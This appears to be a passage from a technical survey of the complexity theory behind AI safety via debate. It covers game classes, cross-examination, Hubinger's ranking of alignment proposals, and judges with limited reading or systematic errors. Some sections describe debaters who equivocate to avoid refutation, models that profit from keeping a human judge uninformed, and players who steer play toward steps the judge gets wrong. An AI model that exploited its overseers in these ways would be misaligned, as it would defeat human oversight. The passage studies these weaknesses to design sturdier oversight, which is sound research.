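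*The Entangled Quantum Polynomial Hierarchy Collapses* (Grewal and Yirka, 2024) extended the lemma to games in which the players take turns announcing probability distributions over messages. For any constant number of turns, short lists are still enough, and these games decide only problems in the polynomial hierarchy.

### What one turn can decide

The class S₂P contains the problems that one-turn games can decide when neither the judge nor the players need to randomise. On every input, the player arguing for the correct answer has a single message that wins against everything the other player could send. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, call these messages irrefutable certificates.

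For example, suppose the question is whether the most valuable selection of items that fits in a bag has an even value. Each player sends a selection. The judge discards any that is too heavy, takes the more valuable of those that remain, and accepts if its value is even. In the four-item example above, the best selection is A and C, worth 20, so the yes-player wins by sending it. If the no-player sends B and C, worth 19, the judge still uses A and C because they are worth more.

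S₂P contains every problem that a polynomial-time program can solve with an NP oracle, as Gajulapalli and colleagues note. It also lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because a player with an irrefutable message can send it first and still win.

In many one-turn games, neither player has an irrefutable message. For example, if the yes-player wins when two one-bit messages match, each player has to randomise. But mixed strategies don't let one-turn games decide any more problems, provided there is a gap between the game's values on yes-instances and no-instances. Suppose these values are 2/3 and 1/3 and the messages have 100 bits. We can have each player send a list of 1,248 messages instead. The judge tries every message on one list against every message on the other, which takes 1,557,504 evaluations, and accepts if the yes-player wins more than half of them.

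With ε = 1/6, the lemma guarantees the player on the correct side a list that wins more than half the time against every single message, so the list also wins against every list the opponent could send. The player can send it openly and no longer needs to randomise.

A judge that flips coins can get its random bits from the players instead. It asks each player to add a random string to its message, then combines the two strings, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If one player chooses its string at random, the result is random whatever the other player sends, so each player keeps the guarantee it had when the judge flipped the coins. Fortnow and colleagues use this trick to turn a one-message proof with a randomised judge into a game. As Ghosh and Watrous point out, the class RG(1), which allows both a randomised judge and randomising players, therefore equals S₂P.

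S₂P also describes how hard it is to approximate the value of a succinct game. Fortnow and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether a game's value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, given a guarantee that one of the two holds, where k may grow only polynomially. This is a promise problem, meaning that the answer doesn't matter on inputs that break the guarantee. They proved that it is complete for the promise version of S₂P. The problem is in the class by the list construction, and it is as hard as any problem in the class because every S₂P game is itself a succinct game with value 1 or 0.

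### Finding a good strategy

Fortnow and colleagues gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that uses an NP oracle to find a good list. The algorithm simulates repeated play of the game. One player starts by giving all messages equal probability, and after each round a learning rule lowers the probability of the messages that did badly. In each round, the other player sends a nearly optimal reply to the current strategy. Averaged over all rounds, both players' strategies are close to optimal. For 100-bit messages and an error of 0.1, about 62,400 rounds would be enough if every reply were optimal.

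The algorithm stores the replies so far instead of the 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, which depend only on those replies. At 100 bits each, 62,400 replies take up less than a megabyte. The oracle helps the algorithm draw a message with the right probability. To find a good reply, it draws a sample of the first player's messages and uses the oracle to check whether any reply beats at least, say, 600 of them. It uses binary search to find the largest number of sampled messages that any one reply beats, and then to find a reply that beats that many.

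At the end, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether any message does too well against either player's list. If one does, it reports failure rather than give a wrong answer. This makes it a ZPP^NP algorithm, and Gajulapalli and colleagues still give ZPP^NP as the best known upper bound for S₂P. Fortnow and colleagues also showed that removing the randomness would be hard. A deterministic algorithm with the same oracle would imply that some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle has no polynomial-size circuits, which would be a major advance in circuit complexity.

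If P equalled NP, the algorithm could answer the oracle's questions itself, so a randomised polynomial-time program could find nearly optimal strategies for every one-turn game. Even then, no polynomial-time program could compute all the exact values, because P differs from EXP. A one-turn game with a gap can therefore still reward a player for NP-hard work such as filling the bag, though playing near equilibrium may require far less computation than finding an exact one.

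### When the value is close to zero

An error of 0.1 is useless if the value may be tiny. A multiplicative approximation instead estimates the value to within a constant factor, such as within 50%, but is probably harder to compute.

One example is the question of whether a given formula with 100 variables has no shorter equivalent. The no-player sends a shorter formula, and the yes-player, without seeing it, sends values for the variables. The yes-player wins if the two formulas differ on those values. If no shorter formula is equivalent, the yes-player can choose the values at random and win with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If a shorter equivalent exists, the no-player sends it and always wins, so the game has value 0. An additive estimate can't distinguish these cases, but a multiplicative one must, because an estimate within 50% of the value is zero only when the value is zero.

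The same construction works for every problem in Π₂, the class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy in which the no-player moves first. Fortnow and colleagues conclude that the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level if multiplicative approximation were in Σ₂, or if it were no harder than additive approximation. They leave open whether multiplicative approximation is anywhere in the hierarchy.

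They did show that it is in PSPACE, using a parallel algorithm by Luby and Nisan. Given the full table of results, this algorithm uses a huge number of processors but takes time only polynomial in the logarithm of the table's size, which is about 200 for a table with 10⁶⁰ entries. A program with polynomial memory can simulate the processors by recomputing earlier values whenever it needs them, and it can look up entries with the small circuit instead of storing the table. This doesn't work for exact values. According to Gutoski and Wu, finding exact solutions of the linear programs that Luby and Nisan approximate is P-hard, so a fast parallel algorithm for them would mean that every polynomial-time computation has one.

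### Sending quantum states

A parallel algorithm also gives the best known bound for one-turn games in which the players send quantum states. *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (Jain and Watrous, 2008) uses one to find approximate equilibria, which puts the problems these games can decide in PSPACE. Ghosh and Watrous proved in 2020 that if one player has to send an ordinary message, the problems lie in ∃·PP, where yes-inputs have short certificates that can be checked in PP. If the judge instead has to measure one player's state first and use the outcome to choose how to measure the other's, the problems lie in P·PP, where an input is a yes-input if more than half of all strings of a certain length pass a test in PP.

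Without such restrictions, nobody had improved on PSPACE in more than a decade, according to Grewal and Yirka. They also found that if the players may entangle their later quantum messages with their earlier ones, games with polynomially many public moves decide only the problems that games with one turn can. The minimax theorem lets the last two moves be swapped, which puts two moves by the same player next to each other, and the player can combine them into one. Ordinary strings don't form a convex set, so this argument fails for ordinary public-move games.

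### What a question adds

In a two-turn game, the judge first sends each player a private question. If the questions have 100 bits and the answers one bit, a pure strategy is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ answers, so the opponent has 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies. For ε = 0.1, the lemma gives a list of more than 10³¹ tables, which is far too long to use.

Feige and Kilian proved that two-turn games with a gap decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Gutoski notes that without an opponent, a player answering a single question could not establish every claim in PSPACE unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Feige and Kilian proved the upper bound with an algorithm that guesses the probabilities in the players' strategies one at a time and reads each only once, so it never has to store a whole strategy.

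| Turns, in games with a gap | Problems decided |
|---|---|
| One | S₂P |
| Two | PSPACE |
| A larger constant number | at least PSPACE, at most EXP |
| Polynomially many | EXP |

In a one-turn game, the question players are rewarded for answering is in S₂P, and a randomised program with an NP oracle can play nearly optimally. With two turns the question may be PSPACE-complete, and with polynomially many it may be EXP-complete. These longer games remain hard even if a small error is allowed, because repeated plays between nearly optimal players still reveal the answer.

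In 2010, Gutoski described the exact power of games with a constant number of turns, three or more, as an open question, and it appears to be open still. Grewal and Yirka's 2024 table of related classes gives results for one, two and polynomially many turns but none in between. The *RG(k)* entry in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue, includes the question of whether every constant number of turns from two up gives PSPACE. In two-turn games, an algorithm can adjust a player's answers to all possible questions at once, but Gutoski explains that it is unclear how to keep such an algorithm accurate enough with more turns.

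The order of the questions also matters. Gutoski and Wu studied games in which the judge finishes its whole conversation with the yes-player before turning to the no-player. The judge can base its questions to the no-player on everything the yes-player said, but these games still decide only problems in PSPACE, even with polynomially many turns. In the game for EXP, the judge has to go back to the yes-player in every round of its search, because it needs both players' accounts of one state to decide which state to ask about next. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, games that decide every problem in EXP must let the judge return to the first player.

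## What changes when a player forgets, has a partner or can be cross-examined?

In the zero-sum games so far, each player remembers everything it has seen and sent, which game theorists call perfect recall. A player has imperfect recall if it must choose some of its messages without knowing all of its own earlier exchanges. Feigenbaum and colleagues studied what a judge can learn from such players. A forgetful player can help the judge, because it is easier to catch in a contradiction.

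### A player that forgets

Four points are each linked to the other three. The yes-player claims to have coloured them with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is impossible. The judge picks a link at random and asks for the colours of its two ends, one at a time. A player that remembers its first answer names a different colour the second time, so the judge learns nothing.

Suppose the player forgets each question after answering it, and can't tell whether a question is the first or the second. Its answer can then depend only on the point in question, so a pure strategy is a fixed table that gives each of the four points a colour. At least two points share a colour, and the judge picks the link between them with probability at least 1/6. Drawing the table at random beforehand doesn't help the player, because every table has such a pair.

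The same test works on a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, if a short program computes which points are linked. Deciding whether three colours are enough for such a network is NEXP-complete. The certificate is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ colours, which is too long to send. But a forgetful player has to answer as if it held such a table, and the judge can look up any entry by asking for it.

A false table may contain only one bad link, though, and a random test would almost never find it. The small chance of finding it is enough for an exact threshold, but not for a gap. To get a gap, the judge asks for values of polynomials that encode the table, as in the game for EXP, so that a large share of the tests can detect a single bad link.

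Feigenbaum reports that if only the yes-player has imperfect recall, the games decide exactly the problems in NEXP, with either kind of threshold. If only the no-player has imperfect recall, they decide exactly the problems in coNEXP, where no-inputs have exponentially long certificates. One such problem is whether every three-colouring of a huge network fails.

The short-list lemma from the discussion of one-turn games explains why NEXP is the limit when there is a gap. In longer games the lemma's lists of the yes-player's tables are exponentially long, which is too long for the judge but not for a NEXP certificate. Given such a list as the certificate, a program can find the no-player's best reply in exponential time by searching the tree of plays. The search depends on the no-player's perfect recall, which lets the program choose the best message separately in each situation the no-player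 can recognise.

If the no-player forgets too, one entry in its table may determine its message at many stages of the game, so the program can no longer choose each message separately and has to consider every table the no-player might use. A yes-input is then one for which some list does well against every table. This puts the problem in the second level of the exponential hierarchy, the exponential-time version of the polynomial hierarchy.

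### Partners and rival teams

Two partners who agree on a strategy and then answer in separate rooms are much like one forgetful player, since neither knows what the other was asked. But they can use different answer tables, so the judge must sometimes ask both about the same point. In the four-point network, suppose the judge does this half the time and otherwise asks each partner about one end of a random link. The partners then fail with probability at least 1/12 if their tables are identical and at least 1/8 if they differ.

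MIP is the class of problems that such a team can prove to a judge with no opponent present. Gutoski recounts that MIP equals NEXP, even with only two partners and two turns, whereas a single prover can prove only problems in PSPACE. By the list argument, adding an opponent with perfect recall doesn't take the team beyond NEXP.

Suppose the judge must decide whether the longest route that never repeats a junction in a huge road map has an even number of roads. One team alone couldn't in general prove that no longer route exists, unless NEXP equals coNEXP, but the judge can settle the question with the help of a rival team. Each team states a length. The judge takes the larger number and questions that team's partners separately about the route. If their proof fails, the team loses. Otherwise, the judge accepts if the number is even. The team on the correct side can win by stating the true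 maximum, because its opponents can't prove a longer route and the judge ignores a shorter one.

Competing teams can decide every problem that an exponential-time program can solve with an NP oracle, a class written EXP^NP. The program may send the oracle exponentially long questions. The upper bound is that every problem the teams decide is in both Σ₂ and Π₂ at the second level of the exponential hierarchy, because the list argument works from either side. Gutoski credits both bounds to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, who derived them for two forgetful players.

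These results apply when partners can draw their joint strategy in secret beforehand. If each partner has to randomise alone, equilibria become hard to find even when the input includes the full table of payoffs. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but no fast general method of finding one is known. Linear programming finds an equilibrium between two single players in polynomial time.

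The judge's gain also depends on the partners' answers being truly separate. Gutoski studied partners who may use any no-signalling strategy, where the probabilities of one partner's answers don't depend on the other's question. This rules out sending messages but still allows correlations that separated people couldn't produce. In the colouring test, two such partners could give the same random colour when the judge asks about the same point, and different random colours when it asks about different points. Each partner names each colour with probability 1/3, whatever the other is asked, yet they pass every test on any network, including the one with four points.

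Gutoski proved that two-turn games still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when each player has a partner of this kind.

However, a wider choice of strategies doesn't always weaken the proofs. Partners who share entangled quantum particles have more strategies than ordinary partners and fewer than no-signalling ones. Entanglement helps dishonest partners cheat, but it also lets honest ones pass harder tests. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen showed that entangled partners can prove any claim in RE, the class of problems whose yes-inputs a program can confirm in finite time. One such claim is that a given program eventually halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

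### Questioning a copy

A computer program can be made to forget by restoring an earlier copy. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues turned this into a debate rule called cross-examination in *Writeup*, a 2020 account of research at OpenAI. A debater may question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a particular claim. The copy has no record of anything that happened afterwards.

They introduced the rule after running debates between people on tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by changing what their words meant. In one debate, air escapes from a floating iceberg, and a debater argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the second follows only if it also includes the air. If an opponent attacks either step, the debater can defend it by switching to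 the meaning that makes it true.

With cross-examination, the opponent asks a copy of the debater which meaning it intended, then attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical examples. Because people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested that a teammate who has left the room could answer from the debater's notes up to the relevant point, but they had not tested this.

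In theory, they say, the rule raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The colouring problem gives a short proof that it reaches at least NEXP:

1. The yes-player claims that a huge network has a valid three-colouring, and the game saves a copy of the player at that moment.
2. The no-player names a link. It asks ten fresh copies for the colour of one end and ten more for the colour of the other. No copy knows what the others were asked.
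3. The no-player shows the judge one answer for each end. If the two colours match, the no-player wins, and otherwise the yes-player wins.

If a valid colouring exists, all the copies can answer from the same one, and the yes-player always wins. If none exists, giving each point the colour that copies name most often for it must give both ends of some link the same colour. A copy asked about either end names that colour with probability at least 1/3. If the no-player names that link, it therefore hears the shared colour at least once from each group of ten with probability at least (1 − (2/3)¹⁰)², or about 97%.

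As with imperfect recall, the yes-player can't adapt an answer to earlier questions. But in the games that Feigenbaum and colleagues studied, the yes-player can draw its table in secret, so the judge needs polynomials to expose a single bad link. With cross-examination, the no-player knows how the copies tend to answer and asks about the bad link directly. Since both debaters may cross-examine, the same argument with the sides swapped also covers coNEXP.

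Barnes and colleagues argue that the debaters know each other's answers because they are copies. In practice they may not know them, since copies assigned to opposite sides could use their computing time differently. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium under this assumption. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where partners cannot secretly agree on a move and lose if their moves differ. Opponents can beat a predictable team, while partners who each choose at random disagree two thirds of the time. Whichever team can respond to the other's policy has the advantage. Similarly, in the colouring game, a yes-player that could predict which link the no-player would name would put the bad link elsewhere.

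*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater simulates the judge's computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. Nobody questions a copy, and these debates can decide only problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint that depends only on the input's length.

### Ranking training methods by class

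In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared proposals for training AI systems by the complexity class each can reach. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, a human judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. Hubinger corrected his results within a week, and the table gives the corrected version.

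| Class | Training proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making; amplification; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

In amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who can ask the model smaller questions. The approval-based version trains the model on the human's approval of its answers instead. In recursive reward modelling, the human rates a model's work with help from other models. R contains every problem that some program always solves in finite time.

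Market making, described in *AI safety via market making*, also uses two models. The first predicts what a human will think of a question at the end of the procedure, and the second shows text to the human that is meant to move their opinion as far as possible from the prediction. A prediction is stable if nothing the second model can show would move the human away from it.

Suppose the question is the sum of 4, 7, 9 and 1, and the human can add only two numbers at a time. The human accepts z as the sum of a list only when shown that the first model predicts x for the first half and y for the second, and that x + y = z. For a single number, the human accepts the number itself. The first model's predictions for single numbers therefore have to be right, and so do its predictions for the two halves, which are 4 + 7 = 11 and 9 + 1 = 10. If it predicted 20 for the whole list, the second model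 would cite 11 and 10 and the human would conclude 21, so the true sum is the only stable prediction.

To reach EXP, Hubinger replaces the sums with questions about a long computation, such as which symbol is in cell j of the memory after i steps. The human accepts an answer only if it follows from the first model's predictions for the previous step. Even if the computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, i and j are only about 100 bits each, and the human checks one step. The starting state is known, so every later prediction must be right too. The other three proposals now listed under EXP were under PSPACE in Hubinger's first list, because his proof put the program's entire memory into each question. Asking about one cell at a time removed that limit.

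A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length, which may contain further pointers. With pointers, the human can pass on a memory too long to read and look only at the cell the program is using. The proof then works for any program that always halts. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, notes that with pointers the judge does at most a fixed polynomial amount of work, while the players may need to do unbounded work to prepare.

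All the entries are lower bounds, so a proposal listed below another isn't necessarily weaker. They also assume that the human solves every problem in P without error, that training finds an optimal model however hard the problem is, and that the human can consult the models during training. The practical value of such claims about optimal play is disputed (as discussed earlier). For market making, it's also unclear whether the optimum in the proof is stable once the human listens to ordinary arguments.

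One danger is circular reasoning. The second model could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing the prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger's proofs rule this out because each argument may cite only simpler cases, but outside mathematics it is often unclear which case is simpler.

Another objection is that the second model may profit from leaving the human uninformed. Suppose 1,000 coins have been flipped, and the human estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half the unseen coins. If the second model reveals every coin, the first can predict the true count, and the second gains nothing. If it reveals one coin at random and stops, the human's estimate is either 499.5 or 500.5. The first model can't predict which, so the second gains something every time, and full disclosure isn't stable.

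Hubinger replied that he wants the second model to treat the current predictions as fixed and choose the best next message, ignoring how its general policy affects what the first model learns to predict. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which models trade claims at posted prices, and counts this short-sightedness among the method's intended advantages. But Hubinger acknowledges that ordinary training doesn't guarantee short-sightedness, and that nobody knows whether the extra constraints he proposes would produce it.

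## How much must the judge read, and what happens when it errs?

The judges in the theorems so far read every message and never make a mistake. A polynomial-time judge has time to read them all, but one play of the midpoint game with 1,000-bit states produces about a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words of English text. A human judge would want to read much less and would sometimes make mistakes.

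### A few random bits

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagine a voter who only has time to hear a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can sample a few bits at random and tell with near certainty who won.

In a checkable debate system, both players see every move and the judge reads the whole input. The judge then flips O(log n) coins to choose which bits of the transcript to read, and it decides after reading only a constant number of them, however long the transcript is. On a yes-input, the yes-player can always win. On a no-input, the no-player can keep the judge's chance of error to at most 1/2, and a few more samples reduce it further. Checkable debate systems decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

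A single false bit in a million can change the winner of an ordinary transcript, and a judge that samples ten random bits would almost certainly miss it. The players need a format in which a losing transcript differs from every winning one in a constant fraction of its bits. Drucker calls this property stability in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. Condon and colleagues add the necessary redundancy in two stages.

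The first stage lets the judge read only four rounds of a modified formula game. In each round, a player writes a tree of its replies to every line of play its opponent has raised so far. An honest player never changes a reply, so its last tree contains all its earlier ones. At the end, the judge reads each player's last tree. The two trees share exactly one path, and if that path gives every variable a value, the judge evaluates the formula.

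If the path stops early, one of the players has stalled. The judge then picks an earlier pair of consecutive rounds at random. It rules against a player whose earlier tree doesn't fit inside its last one, and against the yes-player if it ignored the no-player's latest move. A yes-player with a false claim can get a pair of rounds past this check only by lengthening the shared path, which it can do at most n − 1 times without completing it, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, the judge chooses among 1,000 pairs, at most 99 of which pass the check this way, so it errs with probability at most 9.9%.

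The second stage reduces what the judge reads from four rounds to a constant number of bits. The players write each move in an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference between two moves over the whole message. One simple code has a bit for every subset of the string's bits, set to 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones. It turns 101 into 01011010 and 100 into 00001111. The original strings differ in one bit out of three, and the encoded ones in four out of eight. This code makes an n-bit string 2ⁿ bits long, so Condon and colleagues apply it only to short pieces and encode longer strings as polynomials first.

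The yes-player then adds a final message with a proof for each possible outcome of the judge's coins. Each proof shows either that the judge would have accepted after reading the full rounds or that the no-player encoded a move badly. The proofs rely on the PCP theorem, which states that the certificate for any problem in NP can be written so that reading a few random bits of it is enough to check it. The judge flips O(log n) coins, which have only polynomially many outcomes, so the final message isn't too long.

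Without coin flips, the judge would read the same few positions every time. A polynomial-time program could try every combination of those bits (1,024 for ten bits) and work out who wins, so such games decide only problems in P.

The encoding also makes the transcript longer. Drucker estimates that the approach of Condon and colleagues makes it grow at least as fast as the cube of its original length. His own version keeps the length almost proportional to the size of the judge's circuit by using codes designed for conversations over a noisy line.

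### Approximation can be just as hard

The theorem has a consequence for quantified formulas with three variables in each bracket. Condon and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard even to estimate, within a certain constant factor, how many brackets the yes-player can guarantee to make true.

To see why, suppose the judge reads ten bits. For each outcome of its coins, its decision is a condition on ten bits of the transcript. This condition can be written as at most 1,024 brackets of ten variables, or 8,192 brackets of three if the yes-player chooses some extra variables at the end. Combine the brackets for all outcomes into one formula, whose variables are the transcript bits and the extra variables. On a yes-input, the yes-player can make every bracket true. On a no-input, the no-player can make the judge reject for at least half the outcomes, and each rejection makes at least one bracket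 false, so at least one bracket in 16,384 is false. A program that could tell these two cases apart would solve every problem in PSPACE.

Some quantities are hard to estimate even very roughly. In generalised geography, the yes-player may want to keep the marker moving for as long as possible, even if it eventually loses. Estimating the number of moves it can guarantee to within a factor of nᵃ is PSPACE-hard for some positive constant a. Feigenbaum describes another problem, in which a traveller crosses a network whose links may fail along the way. Estimating the traveller's best chance of getting across is PSPACE-hard, even to within a certain exponentially large factor.

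### Counting the input as well

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity, a stricter measure of reading that counts every bit the judge reads from both the input and the transcript. The judge is deterministic and can use what it has read to choose which bit to read next.

Suppose the players disagree about the output of a circuit with s gates, and the judge knows how the gates are connected. The player who claims the output is 0 writes down the value of every gate. The opponent then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the last gate's value is 1. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs. That is log₂ s + 3 bits in all, or 23 for a circuit with 1,048,576 gates.

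After an ordinary debate, the players can use the same method to check the judge's computation on the transcript. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate whose judge is a polynomial-size circuit, so the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits. Conversely, a judge that reads a·log n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ positions across all possible transcripts. The players can skip the rounds it never reads, and a polynomial-size table can describe how it chooses each position. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that O(log n) queries decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, with this table as the hint.

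The bound on how many bits the judge must read depends on the size of its circuit. For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the bound is 23 bits if the circuit has about n gates and about 63 if it has n³. The paper gives a figure of about 20 queries for an input of this length, whatever the problem, which is too optimistic as a general bound.

However, twenty bits is the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on each of a million input bits, such as whether the number of ones is odd. A judge that reads 19 bits has fewer than 2¹⁹ = 524,288 positions it could look at, so it would ignore some of the input. Letting the judge flip coins lowers the minimum only slightly, to no less than log n − 3 bits for an input of n bits. For each input bit that matters, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. The paper constructs a single transcript that could arise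 with either input, so the judge has to read the bit itself to tell them apart.

Condon and colleagues get a constant instead of a logarithm because their judge flips coins and they don't count the input bits it reads. Both conditions are necessary. If input bits are counted, the bound of log n − 3 applies even when the judge flips coins. Without coin flips, a judge that reads only a constant number of bits besides the input can decide only problems in P.

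Proving much higher lower bounds would be difficult. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 queries would also prove that any circuit for it needs at least 8n gates, since a smaller circuit would give a debate with fewer queries. The best known circuit bound when the paper appeared was about 5n gates. The unreviewed OpenAI proof mentioned in the discussion of complexity classes would improve on that bound if it is correct, since n(log n)ᵃ eventually exceeds every constant multiple of n.

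### Asking a person

In these schemes, the judge checks one gate or a few bits of an encoded message. But many questions people want a debate to settle depend on human judgement, such as whether a summary is fair. Theorists model this judgement as an oracle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the judge's program corresponds to a plan in ordinary language, and each query to the oracle is a specific question for a person. The program can use the person's answers but cannot inspect how the person reached them.

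A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle. The two-player theorem for PSPACE relativises. In the formula game, the formula may contain questions to the oracle. The players choose the variables as before, and the judge asks those questions at the end. In the midpoint game, the disputed step may be a question the program asked the oracle and the answer it received, which the judge can check by asking the same question. The tree search also works unchanged.

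For interactive proofs with one prover, the corresponding theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise. Suppose a program can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different replies, and a prover claims that a certain person would find none of them offensive. An opponent can refute a false claim by naming an offensive reply, and the judge needs to ask the person only once. Without an opponent, the judge has to choose which replies to ask about, and it can ask about only polynomially many. If just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ is offensive, a lying prover can behave exactly as it would if none were, and the judge will almost certainly miss it.

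Sum-check, the algebraic method that lets a single prover convince a judge in other settings, doesn't help here. It would require the judge to evaluate a polynomial at points where a bit has a value such as 37 modulo 101, but a person can only judge replies whose bits are 0 or 1. One could define the other values by combining the person's answers about ordinary replies, but that could take all 2¹⁰⁰ answers. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, recount that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when the oracle's answers are random.

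Geoffrey Irving therefore treats relativisation as a test of whether a proof scheme is relevant to human judges, who can answer questions but can't be rewritten as polynomials. Debate passes, and so does cross-examination, in which one player questions copies of the other. The theorem that two cooperating partners can prove everything in NEXP fails, because its proof also uses algebra. Irving calls the test a heuristic and thinks passing it is necessary but not sufficient, partly because an oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines. He also accepts that someone might find a useful exception, since methods that don't relativise are often stronger.

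Exceptions need an extra assumption about the oracle or the computation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent construction for a single prover that works if the oracle's answers have a simple algebraic form, or if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. A language model used as a judge is another special case because all its gates are known. A prover could in principle use algebra to show what the model would answer, but not that the answer was right.

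The checkable debates of Condon and colleagues also fail the test. Russell and Sundaram proved that with a random oracle, a judge that reads at most nᵏ bits of the transcript, for any fixed k, can't even decide every problem in NP. Their example asks whether some string of n²ᵏ bits meets a condition that is checked by questions to the oracle. The judge must read a string to ask about it, and this string is longer than the judge's limit. For the same reason, the bound of log s + 3 can't hold unchanged when some of the gates are questions to a person. If the disputed gate is a question of 5,000 bits, the judge has to read all 5,000. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how questions to people would affect the total.

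### Errors that a player can find

The oracle in these theorems is never wrong, because the right answer to the main question is defined as whatever the program would conclude from the oracle's answers. A real judge can give answers that it would reject after more thought. The harm depends on whether a player can find these mistakes and steer the play towards them.

Suppose the no-player in the midpoint game disputes a true claim about a run of 1,000 steps. By choosing a half each round, it can bring any single step before the judge within ten rounds. Suppose also that the judge wrongly rejects each step with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, but always gives the same verdict on the same step. The chance that it judges all 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The no-player therefore has about a 63% chance of being able to win a game it should lose, by choosing halves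 that lead to a wrongly rejected step.

This judge would be 99.9% accurate in a test on random steps. To keep the chance of an exploitable step below 1%, its error rate would have to be about one in 100,000, or about one in 100 million for a run of a million steps.

The no-player also has to find the step. This is easier if it can study the judge, as it can when players train over many plays with the same language model as judge.

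These figures assume that the judge errs on the same steps every time. If it instead errs at random each time it checks a step, steering doesn't help, because every step is equally likely to produce an error. That is why, in the comparison with paid players, a judge with a 1% random error rate named the right winner in 99% of plays. If the judge always erred on the same 1% of steps, a run of 1,048,576 steps would contain about 10,500 of them, and a no-player that knew one could win every play.

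Repetition reduces random error. If a judge errs 10% of the time, independently on each reading, the majority of nine readings is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands the question, all nine readings will probably be wrong. Repetition can even make an error more likely. If a judge gets a question right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 readings is wrong about 98% of the time.

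Asking nine different people helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If all nine rely on the same faulty textbook, they provide little more evidence than one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in the schemes meant to help them check stronger AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a related point, that debate may fail because nobody has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

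Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, says that a judge's program can overcome noise by sampling enough answers, but has to ask different questions to avoid a systematic error. He proposes a rule for cases where people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. The no-player may choose up to that share of the questions and replace the person's answers to them with anything it likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, the yes-player can then win exactly when it has an argument that holds despite any such set of errors.

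Some arguments withstand a judge's errors much better than others. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers do, the judge can wrongly discount 16 of them and still reach the right verdict, but if only 50 do, a single such mistake reverses the verdict. They design a debate in which a player loses if its opponent shows that its argument depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence. This rule seems reasonable when each piece needs a human judgement, though some true claims can't win under it because their only support is fragile.

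Irving's rule leaves open how to measure the share of errors. People may get only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet wrong, but trained players may lead them to strange questions that people mostly get wrong. We can observe which questions the players ask, but we would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how an experiment could establish ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving replied that more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with. He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop making progress, then lowering it a little. That would base ε on whether debates still make progress rather than on how often people are wrong.

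Another objection is that the yes-player can lose even if the oracle makes no mistakes. Suppose the oracle decides whether any given program halts, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so the no-player could replace all of them. The yes-player would then lose unless it could prove its claim some other way.

### Choosing a rule for the winner

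A judge can also pick the wrong winner without misjudging any evidence, if its rule for comparing the two sides is poor. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study how to choose this rule. Their judge doesn't know which of several scenarios is true, but knows how likely each one is and which arguments each player would have in each scenario. The judge first announces each player's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. The players then choose their arguments at the same time.

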